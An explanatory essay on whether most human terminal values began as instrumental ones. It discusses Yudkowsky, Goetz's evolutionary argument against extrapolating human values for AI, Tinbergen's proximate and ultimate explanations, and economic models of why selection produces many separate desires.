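# Did Most Human Terminal Values Begin as Instrumental Ones?

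## What is a terminal value, and why might removing desires of instrumental origin leave almost none?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. Philosophers also call it an end or an intrinsic desire. An instrumental value is something a person wants only because they believe it leads to something else they want. Money is the usual example, while most lists of terminal values include friendship, knowledge, beauty and fairness.

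Many terminal values may exist only because they were once useful for something else. People who enjoyed company may have left more descendants than people who did not. A child may grow attached to whoever feeds it. Someone may take up a hobby to impress a colleague and still be doing it thirty years later. Whether most terminal values began this way, and whether that is a reason to give them up, matters to anyone designing a method for working out what people would want if they thought harder, because such a method has to specify which desires count.

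### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives an example in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. Someone who wants chocolate decides to drive to the supermarket to get some, and pockets the keys needed to open the car door. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The person takes the keys back out and phones for a chocolate pizza. The news removed the wish to drive, get into the car and carry keys, but the person still wanted chocolate.

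English blurs this difference because people "want" both to save a sister's life and to give her penicillin. Yudkowsky points out a problem with defining instrumental values as things a person wants only if they have certain consequences, and terminal values as things a person wants whatever the consequences. He would not save his sister if doing so would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, but it would be odd to conclude that he only ever wanted her alive as a means to keeping the planet intact.

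His repair comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. An idealised chooser needs four things:

- a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies);
- a list of actions (give penicillin, withhold it);
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the chooser wants it (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies);
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action (with penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, without it 0.3).

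The expected utility of an action A is then the sum, over all outcomes O, of the utility of O times the probability of O given A:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the chooser gives the penicillin.

Terminal values are part of the utility function. The black hole is no longer a puzzle, because an outcome here includes everything that follows from the action. "She lives, and then a black hole swallows the Earth" is a different outcome from "she lives", and it has a different utility.

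Penicillin has no utility of its own. Instrumental values appear only when the chooser starts to represent how one event leads to another. Suppose that some state B (being in the car) tends to lead to C (being at the shop), however B comes about. A planner who wants C can save effort by first looking for a way to reach B. For Yudkowsky, the value of B is only this shortcut in the calculation, and a sensible planner drops it wherever it fails. For example, ripping the car door off with a steam shovel is one way of getting into the car, but nobody who wants to drive to the shop would do it.

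Instrumental values therefore change with beliefs. A brother who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting to give it, even though his utility function would be the same. Here, "psychological instrumentality" means this dependence of a desire on the person's own belief that its object leads to something else they want.

The four ingredients don't include how a value originated. The number beside "she lives" would be the same whether the brother was born caring about her, came to care because she shared her sweets, or decided one day that he ought to. Yudkowsky also doubts that the brain keeps a full history of how it got its values. People have to reconstruct that history, mostly by asking themselves whether they would still want X if Y were not so, and he thinks the reconstruction easily goes wrong. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment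 to see that reducing crime is itself a means to human life and happiness.

Actual desires also don't always fit neatly into the two definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. His desire is both intrinsic and instrumental. A desire is merely instrumental only if no part of it is for the thing's own sake. Philosophers also describe realizer desires, which are for an instance of something the person wants rather than a means to it. For example, a person who wants to be tolerant may want not to yell at a drunk in the street because keeping quiet is an instance of tolerance, rather than a step towards it.

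The traditional argument for terminal values concerns what is good rather than what people want, but a similar argument applies to wants. Helping people in need may be good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it pleases them. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, the chain has to stop at something that is good in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) sets out this argument and reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of stopping points, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, cooperation, a just distribution of goods, achievement, freedom, novelty and the esteem of others. Values like these could be excluded if having once been useful disqualifies a value from being terminal.

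### Three ways a value can come from usefulness

Yudkowsky's chain stopped at chocolate, but a biologist can go on to ask why people like sweet and fatty food. The standard answer is that natural selection favoured this liking because ancestors who had it took in more energy, survived more often and left more offspring. A trait's evolutionary function is the effect on ancestors' reproduction that explains why selection favoured it. In *Uncategories and empty categories*, Phil Goetz extends this explanation to everything people care about and concludes that nothing people think they value can be a terminal value.

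Selection cannot have supplied every desire directly, since no one is born wanting the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed that people acquire many intrinsic desires through reward-based learning. The encyclopedia's article on desire illustrates his proposal with a small child who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom. Both are innate rewards, meaning that the brain treats them as good without having learned to. The mother's presence regularly comes before both, so over time the child learns to desire her presence for its own sake. The child may also realize that she is useful and want her for that reason too, but the learning does not require this realization.

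A person can also knowingly adopt something as a means and then keep it. Imagine a woman who takes Italian lessons because her employer plans to send her to Milan. A year later the employer cancels the posting, but by then she is reading Italian novels every evening, and she keeps studying. She would have quit if the posting had been cancelled in week two, so at that point her wish to learn Italian was an instrumental value in exactly Yudkowsky's sense, but after a year it no longer was. The classic term for a motive outliving its original purpose is "functional autonomy", from the American psychologist Gordon Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937).

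The taste for sweetness, the child's attachment and the love of Italian are all instrumental leftovers, meaning values that arose because they served something else and that people now hold for their own sake. More than one process can shape a single value. For instance, selection may have built the appetite for sugar, while learning attached it to a particular chocolate bar.

### Working out what a person would want

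A reflection procedure is any method of working out what a person would want if they knew more, thought more and were more consistent. Philosophers have several, and two will come up repeatedly.

The philosopher John Rawls described reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains it, a person starts from their considered judgments, the moral judgments they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that fit and explain those judgments. Where a principle and a judgment clash, they may revise either one, since even their firmest convictions are provisional, and they continue until the two agree. In the "narrow" version, they only smooth out irregularities in what they already thought. In the "wide" version, which Rawls favoured, they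 also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from other fields, including evolutionary theory.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal about what a very powerful artificial intelligence should aim at. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, asks what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had developed further in one another's company. In his simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The version for a single person matters more for the origins of values, and Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes it separately.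 If a friend asks for orange juice and the fridge holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you guess that the friend would ask for it if they saw inside the fridge. The same article lists reflective equilibrium among the idea's closest antecedents.

Neither procedure removes a desire merely because of its origin, although Yudkowsky does use a desire's history. In another of his cases, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that the desire came from hatred and that his talk of protecting others is rationalisation. Yudkowsky leaves the desire out because a Fred with less hatred would repudiate it and be horrified by it. Discovering the desire's cause is part of how one finds this out. Yudkowsky adds that the procedure should count only those desires a person would want it to count, so someone who thought that leftovers deserve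 no say could, in principle, ask for their removal.

Granting this request in every case means using a filter by origin, which discards every desire that arose because it served something else.

### The emptying argument

A filter by origin may sound like a modest piece of tidying. The worry is that it would clear out the whole house. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Reflection should remove desires that are only means.
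2. A desire that began as a means is only a means.
3. Nearly all human values began as means.
4. So reflection should remove nearly all human values, and almost nothing remains.

The idea that reflection should remove mere means is a philosophical claim about what a good procedure does. A stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates its appeal. A woman wants a gin and tonic, so she wants to mix the contents of a certain bottle with tonic, but the bottle contains petrol. On one theory the encyclopedia describes, which ties reasons to what would in fact satisfy a person's desires, she has no reason to mix that drink. More generally, philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, so a reason to achieve an end is also some reason to take the steps that bring it about. A step that wouldn't bring about the end gets no reason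 from it.

A desire removed from the list of terminal values can still be worth acting on as a means. A procedure that struck "give penicillin" off the list of things worth wanting for themselves would still recommend penicillin for the brother, because it often does cure pneumonia. That recommendation would change only once a better drug came along.

The claim that a desire which began as a means is only a means (step 2) is also philosophical, and the argument depends mostly on it, because it infers a desire's present status from its origin. A supporter might reason that the means got whatever worth it had from the original end. If companionship mattered because it brought protection, then wanting companionship where it offers no protection seems like a mistake. Experiments can show whether people and animals keep wanting a former means after its original payoff has gone, but they can't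 settle whether a desire that persists should count as a terminal value.

Whether nearly all human values began as means (step 3) is an empirical question that depends on evidence from evolutionary biology, psychology and neuroscience, and the evidence may differ from one value to the next. Showing that a value arose because of some past use is much harder than inventing such a use. One could easily go down Frankena's list and suggest that friends helped in fights, esteem attracted partners, and a taste for novelty led people to new food.

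The conclusion follows logically from the three premises, as long as "began as a means" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. But the meaning of the phrase depends on the kind of history a value has.

It is literally true of the Italian lessons, since the woman herself wanted to learn Italian for the sake of Milan and would have said so. On this reading, step 2 is the claim that what a person once wanted as a means can never become an end for them, and step 3 is the claim that nearly all values started as parts of somebody's plan. A filter based on this reading would remove the desire for Italian novels and perhaps many people's devotion to their careers. It would keep the taste for sweetness and the small child's attachment to its mother, unless the child had first wanted her as a means.

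In that child's case, "began as a means" can mean that the desire for the mother formed because she regularly came before an innate reward, food. The child need not have had any belief about that link. On this reading, the filter removes far more desires, including attachments, loyalties and acquired tastes, and leaves only the innate rewards.

In the evolutionary case, a trait "began as a means" if it spread because of its effect on reproduction. No planner or learner wanted one thing for the sake of another. Natural selection has no wants, and the ancestors who enjoyed ripe fruit did not eat it in order to have grandchildren. This reading removes the most desires, since selection presumably shaped innate rewards too, including the satisfaction of hunger. The other two readings at least leave something the person wants, such as the job in Milan or a full stomach, but this one leads back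 only to the spread of genes, which hardly anyone has ever wanted for its own sake.

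## Is a value a mere means because evolution selected it for its usefulness?

Most parents love their children for the children's own sake. Biologists have a good explanation for this love, which is that ancestors who looked after their children had more of them survive to become parents. This may seem to show that the love is a means of spreading the parents' genes. Whether it does depends on what sort of explanation it is.

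### Two ways of answering "why?"

The zoologist Ernst Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started flying south on the night of 25 August. He thought several answers were equally legitimate. Warblers eat insects, so the bird would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. The species had also evolved genes that make a warbler respond to the right signals from its surroundings. The immediate causes included its body's response to the shortening days. Biologists call such causes proximate and the evolutionary ones ultimate.

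Nothing in this list requires the warbler to want descendants. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains that, on Mayr's view, the bird migrates because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour reproduced successfully, and we don't need to assume it has any goal.

The word "ultimate" makes this easy to forget because it sounds like a final aim. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, notes that Mayr later recommended "evolutionary explanation" instead. The word "why" is also ambiguous. Mayr pointed out that it can mean "how come?" or "what for?", and he thought evolutionary biologists were asking "how come?". The biologist David Haig argues that most of Mayr's followers took him to mean "what for?" (summarised in *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*). A trait's history is distinct from its usefulness, since natural selection played no part in the history of some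 traits.

The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen had kept them apart in 1963 by asking four questions about any trait. Nesse sorts two of them as proximate and two as evolutionary. Applied to parental love, they might get answers like these:

| Question | Kind | Answer for parental love |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Proximate | Hormones and brain circuits make a parent attend to the child and feel distress when it cries |
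| How does it develop in an individual? | Proximate | Attachment grows through birth and months of close contact |
| What is its evolutionary history? | Evolutionary | Mammals were caring for their young long before there were humans |
| How has it affected reproduction? | Evolutionary | Children with devoted parents more often lived to have children |

The parent's desire for the child to be safe and happy is part of the answer to how the love works. The spread of genes comes in only in the last row. These answers don't compete, and *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* reports that even biologists who want to revise Mayr's scheme agree that the two kinds of explanation should stay separate.

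The separation also helps us understand failures of parental care. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* discusses infanticide. Postpartum depression is one proximate cause of infanticide, while the evolutionary explanation concerns limited resources and the parents' own survival. Even if that explanation is right, a severely depressed mother is not calculating how many children she could raise later.

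Suppose a couple learn that their only daughter can never have children. If they had wanted her to do well only as a means to more descendants, they should stop caring how she does, just as Yudkowsky's shopper put the car keys back when the earthquake left no chocolate to buy. They may be sad for her, but few parents would stop caring whether she is well. Their love has an evolutionary function, but it isn't psychologically instrumental, because it doesn't depend on their beliefs about genes.

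Mayr mentions an animal in which the difference between a tendency's function and its object is even clearer. A newly hatched goose accepts the first moving thing it can follow as its parent. This tendency presumably spread because that thing was nearly always the gosling's mother, but a gosling that hatches in front of a zoologist will follow the zoologist.

### One criterion, many desires

Biologists measure reproductive success as inclusive fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. If selection favoured traits only for their effect on inclusive fitness, it may seem odd that people want so many other things. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why humans don't simply want inclusive fitness and treat everything else as a means to it.

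He imagines a creature that values everything else only as a means to reproduction. It has sex only to reproduce and sees no point in sex with birth control. It eats because it believes it needs food to have offspring, and gives up sweets as soon as they threaten its health. A grandmother of this species looks after her grandchildren until she becomes a net drain on the family, and then kills herself. The creature needs no separate appetite to keep it from starving, since it knows it must stay alive to reproduce. It doesn't need curiosity either, provided it knows that ancestors who investigated things left more descendants. For this creature, friendship, knowledge and food would be instrumental values in the same sense as the car keys.

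Yudkowsky thinks such a creature is possible in principle but was very unlikely to evolve by natural selection. It would need a great deal of knowledge. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and an animal that tried to maximise it without understanding, for example, why returning favours pays would do badly. A human engineer could perhaps build in the knowledge and redesign the whole brain around it, but selection can only modify brains that already work.

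The brains that evolution had to modify learned from rewards. For millions of years before our ancestors could plan far ahead, animals learned to repeat whatever their brains treated as good. A useful reward had to come soon enough after the behaviour for the animal to learn from it, and also tend to lead to offspring in the long run. Yudkowsky's example is an apple in autumn. Its sugar becomes fat, which gets the animal through the winter, and the animal then mates in spring and has young in summer. The animal doesn't have to know any of this. It only has to like the taste and work out how to get more apples.

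When our ancestors became able to plan, they used the ability to pursue the rewards they already had. This was a much smaller change than replacing all those rewards with a single goal. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire", which include tastes for sugar, sex, status, music, novelty and one's own children. Each was connected with reproduction in the past, but none is a desire for reproduction itself. People still want these things when the connection breaks, so they use condoms to have sex without conceiving.

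This account is a reconstruction, not an experimental result, and the ages at which the various abilities appeared could turn out to be different. But the fact it sets out to explain is hardly in doubt, since many people who enjoy sex go to some trouble not to conceive. Economists and biologists have also built formal models of when selection would favour separate desires over a single desire for offspring.

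The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness itself. Earlier biologists had often modelled animals as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and the models predicted behaviour such as foraging quite well. On Tooby and Cosmides's account, an animal has mechanisms for dealing with things that mattered for fitness in the past, such as food, mates, kin or territory, and it runs them whether or not they help now. People still like sugar, for instance, even where soft drinks are plentiful and this liking can make them ill.

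The psychologist Donald Campbell also called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), a paper on why language models lack drives like ours, uses his idea. An animal that bites into a bitter berry spits it out. Without a sense of taste, it might have swallowed the berry and died. Taste stops the harmful action before natural selection can remove the animal, so it acts in selection's place, which is what "vicarious" means here. More abstract selectors have developed on top of the older ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, while a person who sees a thorn bush can imagine the pain and walk around the bush.

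Heylighen stresses that these mechanisms don't add up to a single score. They respond to different things over different stretches of time, and they often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint and, an hour later, remembers wanting to lose weight. Someone walking confidently towards something may hear a twig crack and decide to run. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because a concern that had been overridden can take over when circumstances change.

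He also calls the selectors "proxies" for natural selection and compares them with exam scores, which are a proxy for what pupils have learned. The comparison could mislead. Exam scores are a mere means because teachers and parents want pupils to understand the subject, and they can fairly complain when a school drills its pupils for the test instead. When a couple use contraception, there is no one who wanted the genes to spread and can complain of getting something less.

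### Goetz and his critic

Goetz accepts that people don't consciously pursue fitness, but he concludes from this that the things they value aren't terminal. In *Uncategories and empty categories*, he writes that the terminal values behind human behaviour are all statements about how common different alleles (variants of a gene) are, though hardly anyone had heard of alleles until recently.

When readers of the website LessWrong argued with Goetz about this at length in 2015, he explained why it mattered. He was criticising Yudkowsky's hope that an AI could act on an improved version of human values. To improve people's thinking, one has to decide which of their actions express values and which are errors. Goetz knew only one way to do this, which was to trace every value back to the terminal values, keep those and discard the instrumental ones. But he thought everything people consciously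 value is instrumental, so this method would discard all of it. This is the emptying argument, and it uses a filter by origin. Goetz took the result as a reason to give up on Yudkowsky's project.

One reader asked about people who take vows of celibacy. Another pointed out that celibacy can spread a person's genes if it helps relatives enough, and a third calculated how much help that would take. In the sense that matters for selection, a person shares half of their genes with a child and a quarter with a niece or nephew. Giving up two children loses 2 × ½ = 1, so a brother or sister would need four extra children, 4 × ¼ = 1, to make up for it, which rarely happens. Goetz's explanation was that human desires usually raised fitness in the environment where they evolved, but sometimes lead to behavior that lowers it. For example, a man who cares about his safety and believes in hell may decide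 that a vow of celibacy is in his long-term interest.

Goetz's most persistent critic said that human minds don't compute anything like inclusive fitness, except by coincidence. Goetz replied that people's thinking can promote their inclusive fitness without their knowing it, just as the computer that controls a robot arm moves the arm by computing numbers, with no representation of an arm. The critic answered that people's thinking doesn't promote their fitness, and gave examples: eating sugar instead of fish, using birth control, spending time on the web, and staying loyal to a fiancée instead of looking for a partner with whom to have more children. Goetz replied that minds maximise fitness slowly, unreliably and not always in the right direction, as any optimisation method does with a complicated function. He granted that some human desires no longer promote fitness at all, but didn't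 think the point worth dwelling on.

The robot-arm comparison shows that a system can have an effect without representing it, but not that the effect is the system's purpose. In the robot's case, the purpose comes from an engineer who wanted the arm to move. People who use contraceptives are also more like a computer that keeps producing its numbers after someone has unplugged the arm.

The critic also said that our values are instrumental only from the point of view of evolution. People don't have to adopt that point of view, and evolution doesn't really have one, because it has no mind. Wanting something for its own sake is something minds do. Goetz answered that point of view is irrelevant. A system's terminal values are whatever it optimises, and that depends on what provides "feedback and error-correction". For humans this is reproductive success. Everything built on it varies, and nothing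 more basic is a target of optimisation.

This criterion is objective, but it gives different answers for different systems. Goetz is right about the feedback if the system is a population, which changes over generations according to who reproduces. A person doesn't get this feedback. A woman who takes the pill for twenty years gets no signal that something has gone wrong, whereas someone who touches a hot stove gets one immediately. Pain, pleasure, disappointment and the reactions of others correct people within their lifetimes. Applied to a person, Goetz's criterion would therefore pick out something like the innate rewards rather than gene frequencies. The person is the relevant system for a reflection procedure, which is supposed to work out what a person wants rather than what a population is changing towards.

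The critic's other main objection was that the regress would not stop at fitness. If a value is instrumental because something else caused it, the same reasoning applies to evolution, which also has causes. The critic proposed entropy (a measure of disorder, which tends to increase) as the process underlying everything. Another reader made the same point by saying that the reason for any value can be traced back to atoms. Goetz replied that selection pushes a species' values in a particular direction while atoms don't, and that humans reduce entropy locally. His argument was stronger here, because selection can explain why people like sugar and not sand, and thermodynamics doesn't explain this. But it shows only that selection is a good place to stop when explaining how humans came to be as they are, and an explanation can stop at something nobody wants.

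A reader who sympathised with Goetz tried a different argument. People trade values off against one another, and to compare two instrumental values, they need some terminal value that says which option is better. The critic answered that people can weigh terminal values directly against each other. This is easy to see with a utility function. Take someone whose utilities follow the rule

U(O) = 2 × (how well their child is doing in O) + 1 × (how much beauty there is in O).

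This person can choose between a house near a good school and a house by the sea, even though neither their child's welfare nor beauty is a means to a third thing. The weights 2 and 1 represent how much the person cares about each. Selection may explain why the weights are roughly what they are, but fitness doesn't appear in the formula.

### Values that conflict, change and look like mistakes

Goetz had better arguments than the one about the robot arm. He challenged his critic to list human terminal values, and predicted that the items would contradict one another, change quickly within individuals and societies, and include some that most of us would rather not have. His sympathiser imagined the critic having a twin who grows up among the Comanche in their raiding days, and suggested, without offering evidence, that the two would probably disagree about what matters and how to share power.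 The critic, also without offering evidence, expected them to agree on nearly everything once they had explained themselves to each other.

Even if Goetz is right that human values conflict and change, it doesn't follow that the values on the list are instrumental. A person can want both solitude and company for their own sake, and later stop wanting one of them. Looking at genes instead wouldn't remove the conflicts, since Goetz himself says that the "terminal values" of different alleles are at odds. Conflict and change may prevent us from producing one consistent and permanent list, which would be a problem for some reflection procedures even if every human value were terminal.

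Goetz's argument about errors is harder to answer. *Human errors, human values* compares the desire to punish criminals with the desire for sex. People want criminals to suffer even when there is a cheaper and painless way to prevent crime. This desire may have evolved because punishment reduced crime, and most of Goetz's readers concluded that it is a mistake now that we can reduce crime by better means. But sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, which we could also arrange more efficiently than by spending years looking for partners in bars, and hardly anyone calls sexual desire a mistake. Goetz asks what rule would make the desire to punish a mistake but not the desire for sex.

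One candidate is to go by what the organism wants and to ignore what the desire evolved for. This protects sex with a condom. In *Ethics is not geometry*, Goetz argues that it protects too much:

- People like fat, sugar and salt because these once made for good nutrition, so by this rule an unhealthy diet expresses a true human value.
- If people fear anything that looks and moves like a snake, then prejudice against a future population of friendly robot snakes is also a value to preserve.
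- Goetz thinks that men naturally enjoy violence, and that this enjoyment would count as well.

He concludes that people have no consistent rule for calling a desire a value or a bias. They go by the culture they already belong to, and then believe they have found a principle.

A reader of *Human errors, human values* suggested looking for symmetries. If two situations are alike in every way that matters and we judge them differently, one of the judgments must be an error. The reader acknowledged that we still have to choose which judgment to keep. People also disagree about what counts as alike. Punishment and sex have both outlived an evolutionary function, but only someone who already thinks that functions matter would treat them as the same case.

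Part of the puzzle goes away if we ask which beliefs a desire depends on, which we can do without knowing anything about evolution. Some people want criminals punished because they believe punishment prevents crime. They would lose interest in punishment if they were shown a painless method that worked better, so they value it instrumentally. Others think wrongdoers deserve to suffer and would want them punished regardless. Similarly, someone who dislikes snakes because of their venom wouldn't mind a harmless robot snake, but someone with a phobia would still avoid it.

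Someone who enjoys hitting strangers may well want to do it for its own sake, which would make it one of their terminal values. Goetz treats this result as embarrassing, but it would be only if calling a value terminal meant that it was good or that the person should keep it. People may have excellent reasons to give up a terminal value, such as the harm it does to others. Some philosophers think a discreditable evolutionary origin can itself be a reason to give up a value, but that claim needs a separate argument.

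### Replacing the enjoyment of scenery

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment. Someone tells you that your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art is an inefficient way of spreading your genes, and offers to replace it with a module that serves the same purpose. If pleasure in a green valley once led people to settle where there was safety and plenty of food, the module will find such places by mechanical reasoning, with more foresight than the pleasure provided. Soares would refuse, even if the operation also made him more attractive, by exactly enough to make up for any potential partners he lost by no longer enjoying art.

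A person should lose nothing by replacing a mere means with a better one. The brother who wanted penicillin for his sister would gladly accept a drug that worked better and wouldn't feel that he had lost anything. People who refuse the module feel that they would lose something, even though the offer guarantees everything that the enjoyment evolved to do.

Soares grants that human desires may be quite a good design for spreading genes, since selection would probably have already found any small change to human psychology that raised fitness by much. To separate this effect from what people want, he imagines a more drastic offer in which you die now and your atoms are made into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms could in any arrangement. Anyone whose only terminal value was inclusive fitness should be delighted to accept. He also asks parents whether they would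 think nearly everything of value was lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. A parent who would still love them cares about the children, not their genes.

Goetz could reply that these refusals reveal only what people consciously want, which he never denied. But that concedes most of the critic's point, because reflection starts from what people want. Goetz could also say that the refusals are another bias, since people tend to cling to what they already have. One way to check is to imagine offering people a module that replaces the pain of a burn with a calm warning that never fails. Many would probably take it, although pain has at least as long an evolutionary history as the love of scenery. If so, a general dislike of being altered can't fully explain the refusals.

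The offer can also distinguish Goetz's two examples. Some people would trade the urge to punish for a reliable and painless way of preventing crime, while those who believe wrongdoers deserve punishment would not. Far fewer would trade sexual desire for a more efficient way of having children. Both desires evolved because they were useful to our ancestors, so that usefulness can't explain why people answer differently.

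## Why would evolution make creatures want anything besides offspring?

Yudkowsky imagines a creature that eats, mates and explores only in order to have descendants. Such a creature ought to have more of them than we do. It therefore seems odd that natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more descendants, produced people who want food for its own sake.

This question bothers economists in particular because their standard models assume that people are rational, and a rational agent with the right goal can work out how to achieve it. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why we don't simply like offspring and treat food as a way of getting them. They point out that fertility fell as incomes rose in modern times, so people evidently choose to have fewer children so that they can have other things they want.

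In the economists' models, an agent that wanted only offspring would do best if it understood the world well enough, but no animal does. The models also show what happens to a desire when the agent's understanding improves, and a reflection procedure is meant to provide that improvement.

### An appetite that corrects a mistake

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) model a creature that makes one decision, whether to accept or reject an option. We can think of the option as a chance to eat, and of success as surviving long enough to reproduce. The creature succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Sometimes eating improves its chances (p > q), and sometimes the food is too dangerous to be worth getting (p < q).

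The creature doesn't know p and q. It gets a noisy signal about each, such as signs of a jealous rival near the food, and turns each signal into an estimate. The model's crucial restriction is that it has to use the same rule for all signals, however reliable or unreliable they are. Its estimated gain from accepting is

δ = (its estimate of p) − (its estimate of q),

while the true gain is Δ = p − q.

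Success has a utility of 1 for the creature and failure has a utility of 0. The act of accepting can have a utility of its own, y. If y is zero, the creature eats only because it believes that eating will help it survive and reproduce. If y is positive, it also likes eating. It accepts whenever

y + δ > 0.

Selection favours whichever y leads to success most often. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that y = 0 is best if the creature processes its information flawlessly, and otherwise only if its errors happen to cancel out. A creature that processes information flawlessly will still make mistakes, because its signals are noisy, but a liking for food would only add more.

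In general, the best y is the one for which

E(Δ | δ = −y) = 0.

This formula describes the occasions when the creature can't decide whether to eat because its appetite balances its doubts (y + δ = 0). If eating on these occasions would improve its chances on average, creatures with slightly more appetite will do better, and if eating would harm its chances, creatures with slightly less will. Selection can therefore reach the best value by small steps.

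In one of their numerical examples, a creature's chance of success after eating, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature perceives it perfectly. Its chance of success without the meal, q, is always 1/3, but its signal about q is random, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The creature takes both signals at face value, so on average it estimates q at 1/2 instead of 1/3.

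Suppose that p is 0.5 and the useless signal is 0.7. A creature without an appetite estimates its gain from eating as 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so it doesn't eat. This is a mistake, because the true gain is 0.5 − 0.33 = 0.17. A creature with an appetite of y = 1/3 gets 0.33 − 0.2 = 0.13, so it eats.

The same appetite can also mislead it. If p is 0.2 and the signal is 0.4, the estimated gain is again −0.2 and the creature again eats, although now it would have been better off hungry. It can't tell the two occasions apart by its estimate. What matters is which sort of mistake is more costly on average. When the estimated gain is t, the average value of p is (1 + t)/2, so the true gain averages

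(1 + t)/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + t/2.

This is zero at t = −1/3, so the best appetite is y = 1/3. The same assumptions give these success rates:

| Creature | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Misjudges q, has no appetite (y = 0) | 50% |
| Misjudges q, has the best appetite (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Misjudges q, has so much appetite that it always eats (y = 1) | 50% |
| Knows that q is 1/3, has no appetite (y = 0) | 55.6% |

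If offspring are proportional to success, an advantage of 2.5 percentage points is enough for the descendants of the creature with y = 1/3 to outnumber those of the creature with no appetite by two to one after about fifteen generations.

The creature in the last row does better still, but Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to improve beliefs than to adjust desires. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking leads to the most offspring, however complicated the effects of carrots are. It would take vastly more trial and error to build in the knowledge that carrots provide vitamin A and what vitamin A does for the body. An individual can't learn it all from experience either, since many good years in a row don't rule out a famine next year.

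On this account, the strength of a desire depends on how badly our ancestors would have misjudged its object without it, at least in close cases, and not on how useful the object was. An animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't also need to like courtship. Samuelson and Swinkels think our liking for sex suggests that we are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits. Where an individual's own judgement is nearly worthless, the urge can become almost impossible to resist, as with blinking, which hardly anyone can put off for more than a few seconds.

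The model also explains why a steak in front of us is harder to refuse than one we would have to hunt. A hunter may have good information about this week's dangers, so selection should favour relying more on the hunter's beliefs when deciding whether to hunt. A hunter who sees no need to eat a steak already on hand is more likely to be wrong. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can then favour a creature that feels worse for leaving available food uneaten. People who put the cashews away before dinner are managing this kind of desire.

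### What a lineage can learn and an individual can't

Rayo and Robson start from a different division of knowledge. Some facts stayed the same for so long that selection could fit our tastes to them, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy. Other facts are local and brief, such as where the prey is this morning, and only the individual can find them out. Rayo and Robson compare nature to an employer who can't tell a worker what it knows, but can decide what the worker will enjoy. (The employer stands for the effect of selection over many generations.)

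Let F be reproductive success, x the individual's action and s the long-standing information. Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, an individual who maximises

U = F + α(x, s)

will choose the best action in the light of both kinds of information. The extra term α makes some actions attractive in themselves. It contains the lineage's information in the form of a liking, and the individual never needs to know the facts behind it.

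Suppose that x is how much fat to eat and that success falls off with the square of the distance from the ideal amount. The long-standing information points to 10 units. The individual's own evidence points to 4, but it is only a third as precise. The best compromise gives the long-standing information a weight of λ = 3/4:

x = ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5.

An individual who cared only about offspring and had only their own evidence would eat 4. Rayo and Robson's solution adds the term −(λ/(1 − λ))(x − s)², which here is −3(x − 10)². This term makes the individual dislike being far from 10. It gives 10 three times as much weight as their own estimate of 4, so they eat 8.5. If their evidence became perfect, λ would be 0 and the best utility function would no longer include the extra term.

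Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, and our ancestors had plenty of experience of such animals. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether it is safe depends on the particular river, so it makes sense to leave that judgment more to the hiker.

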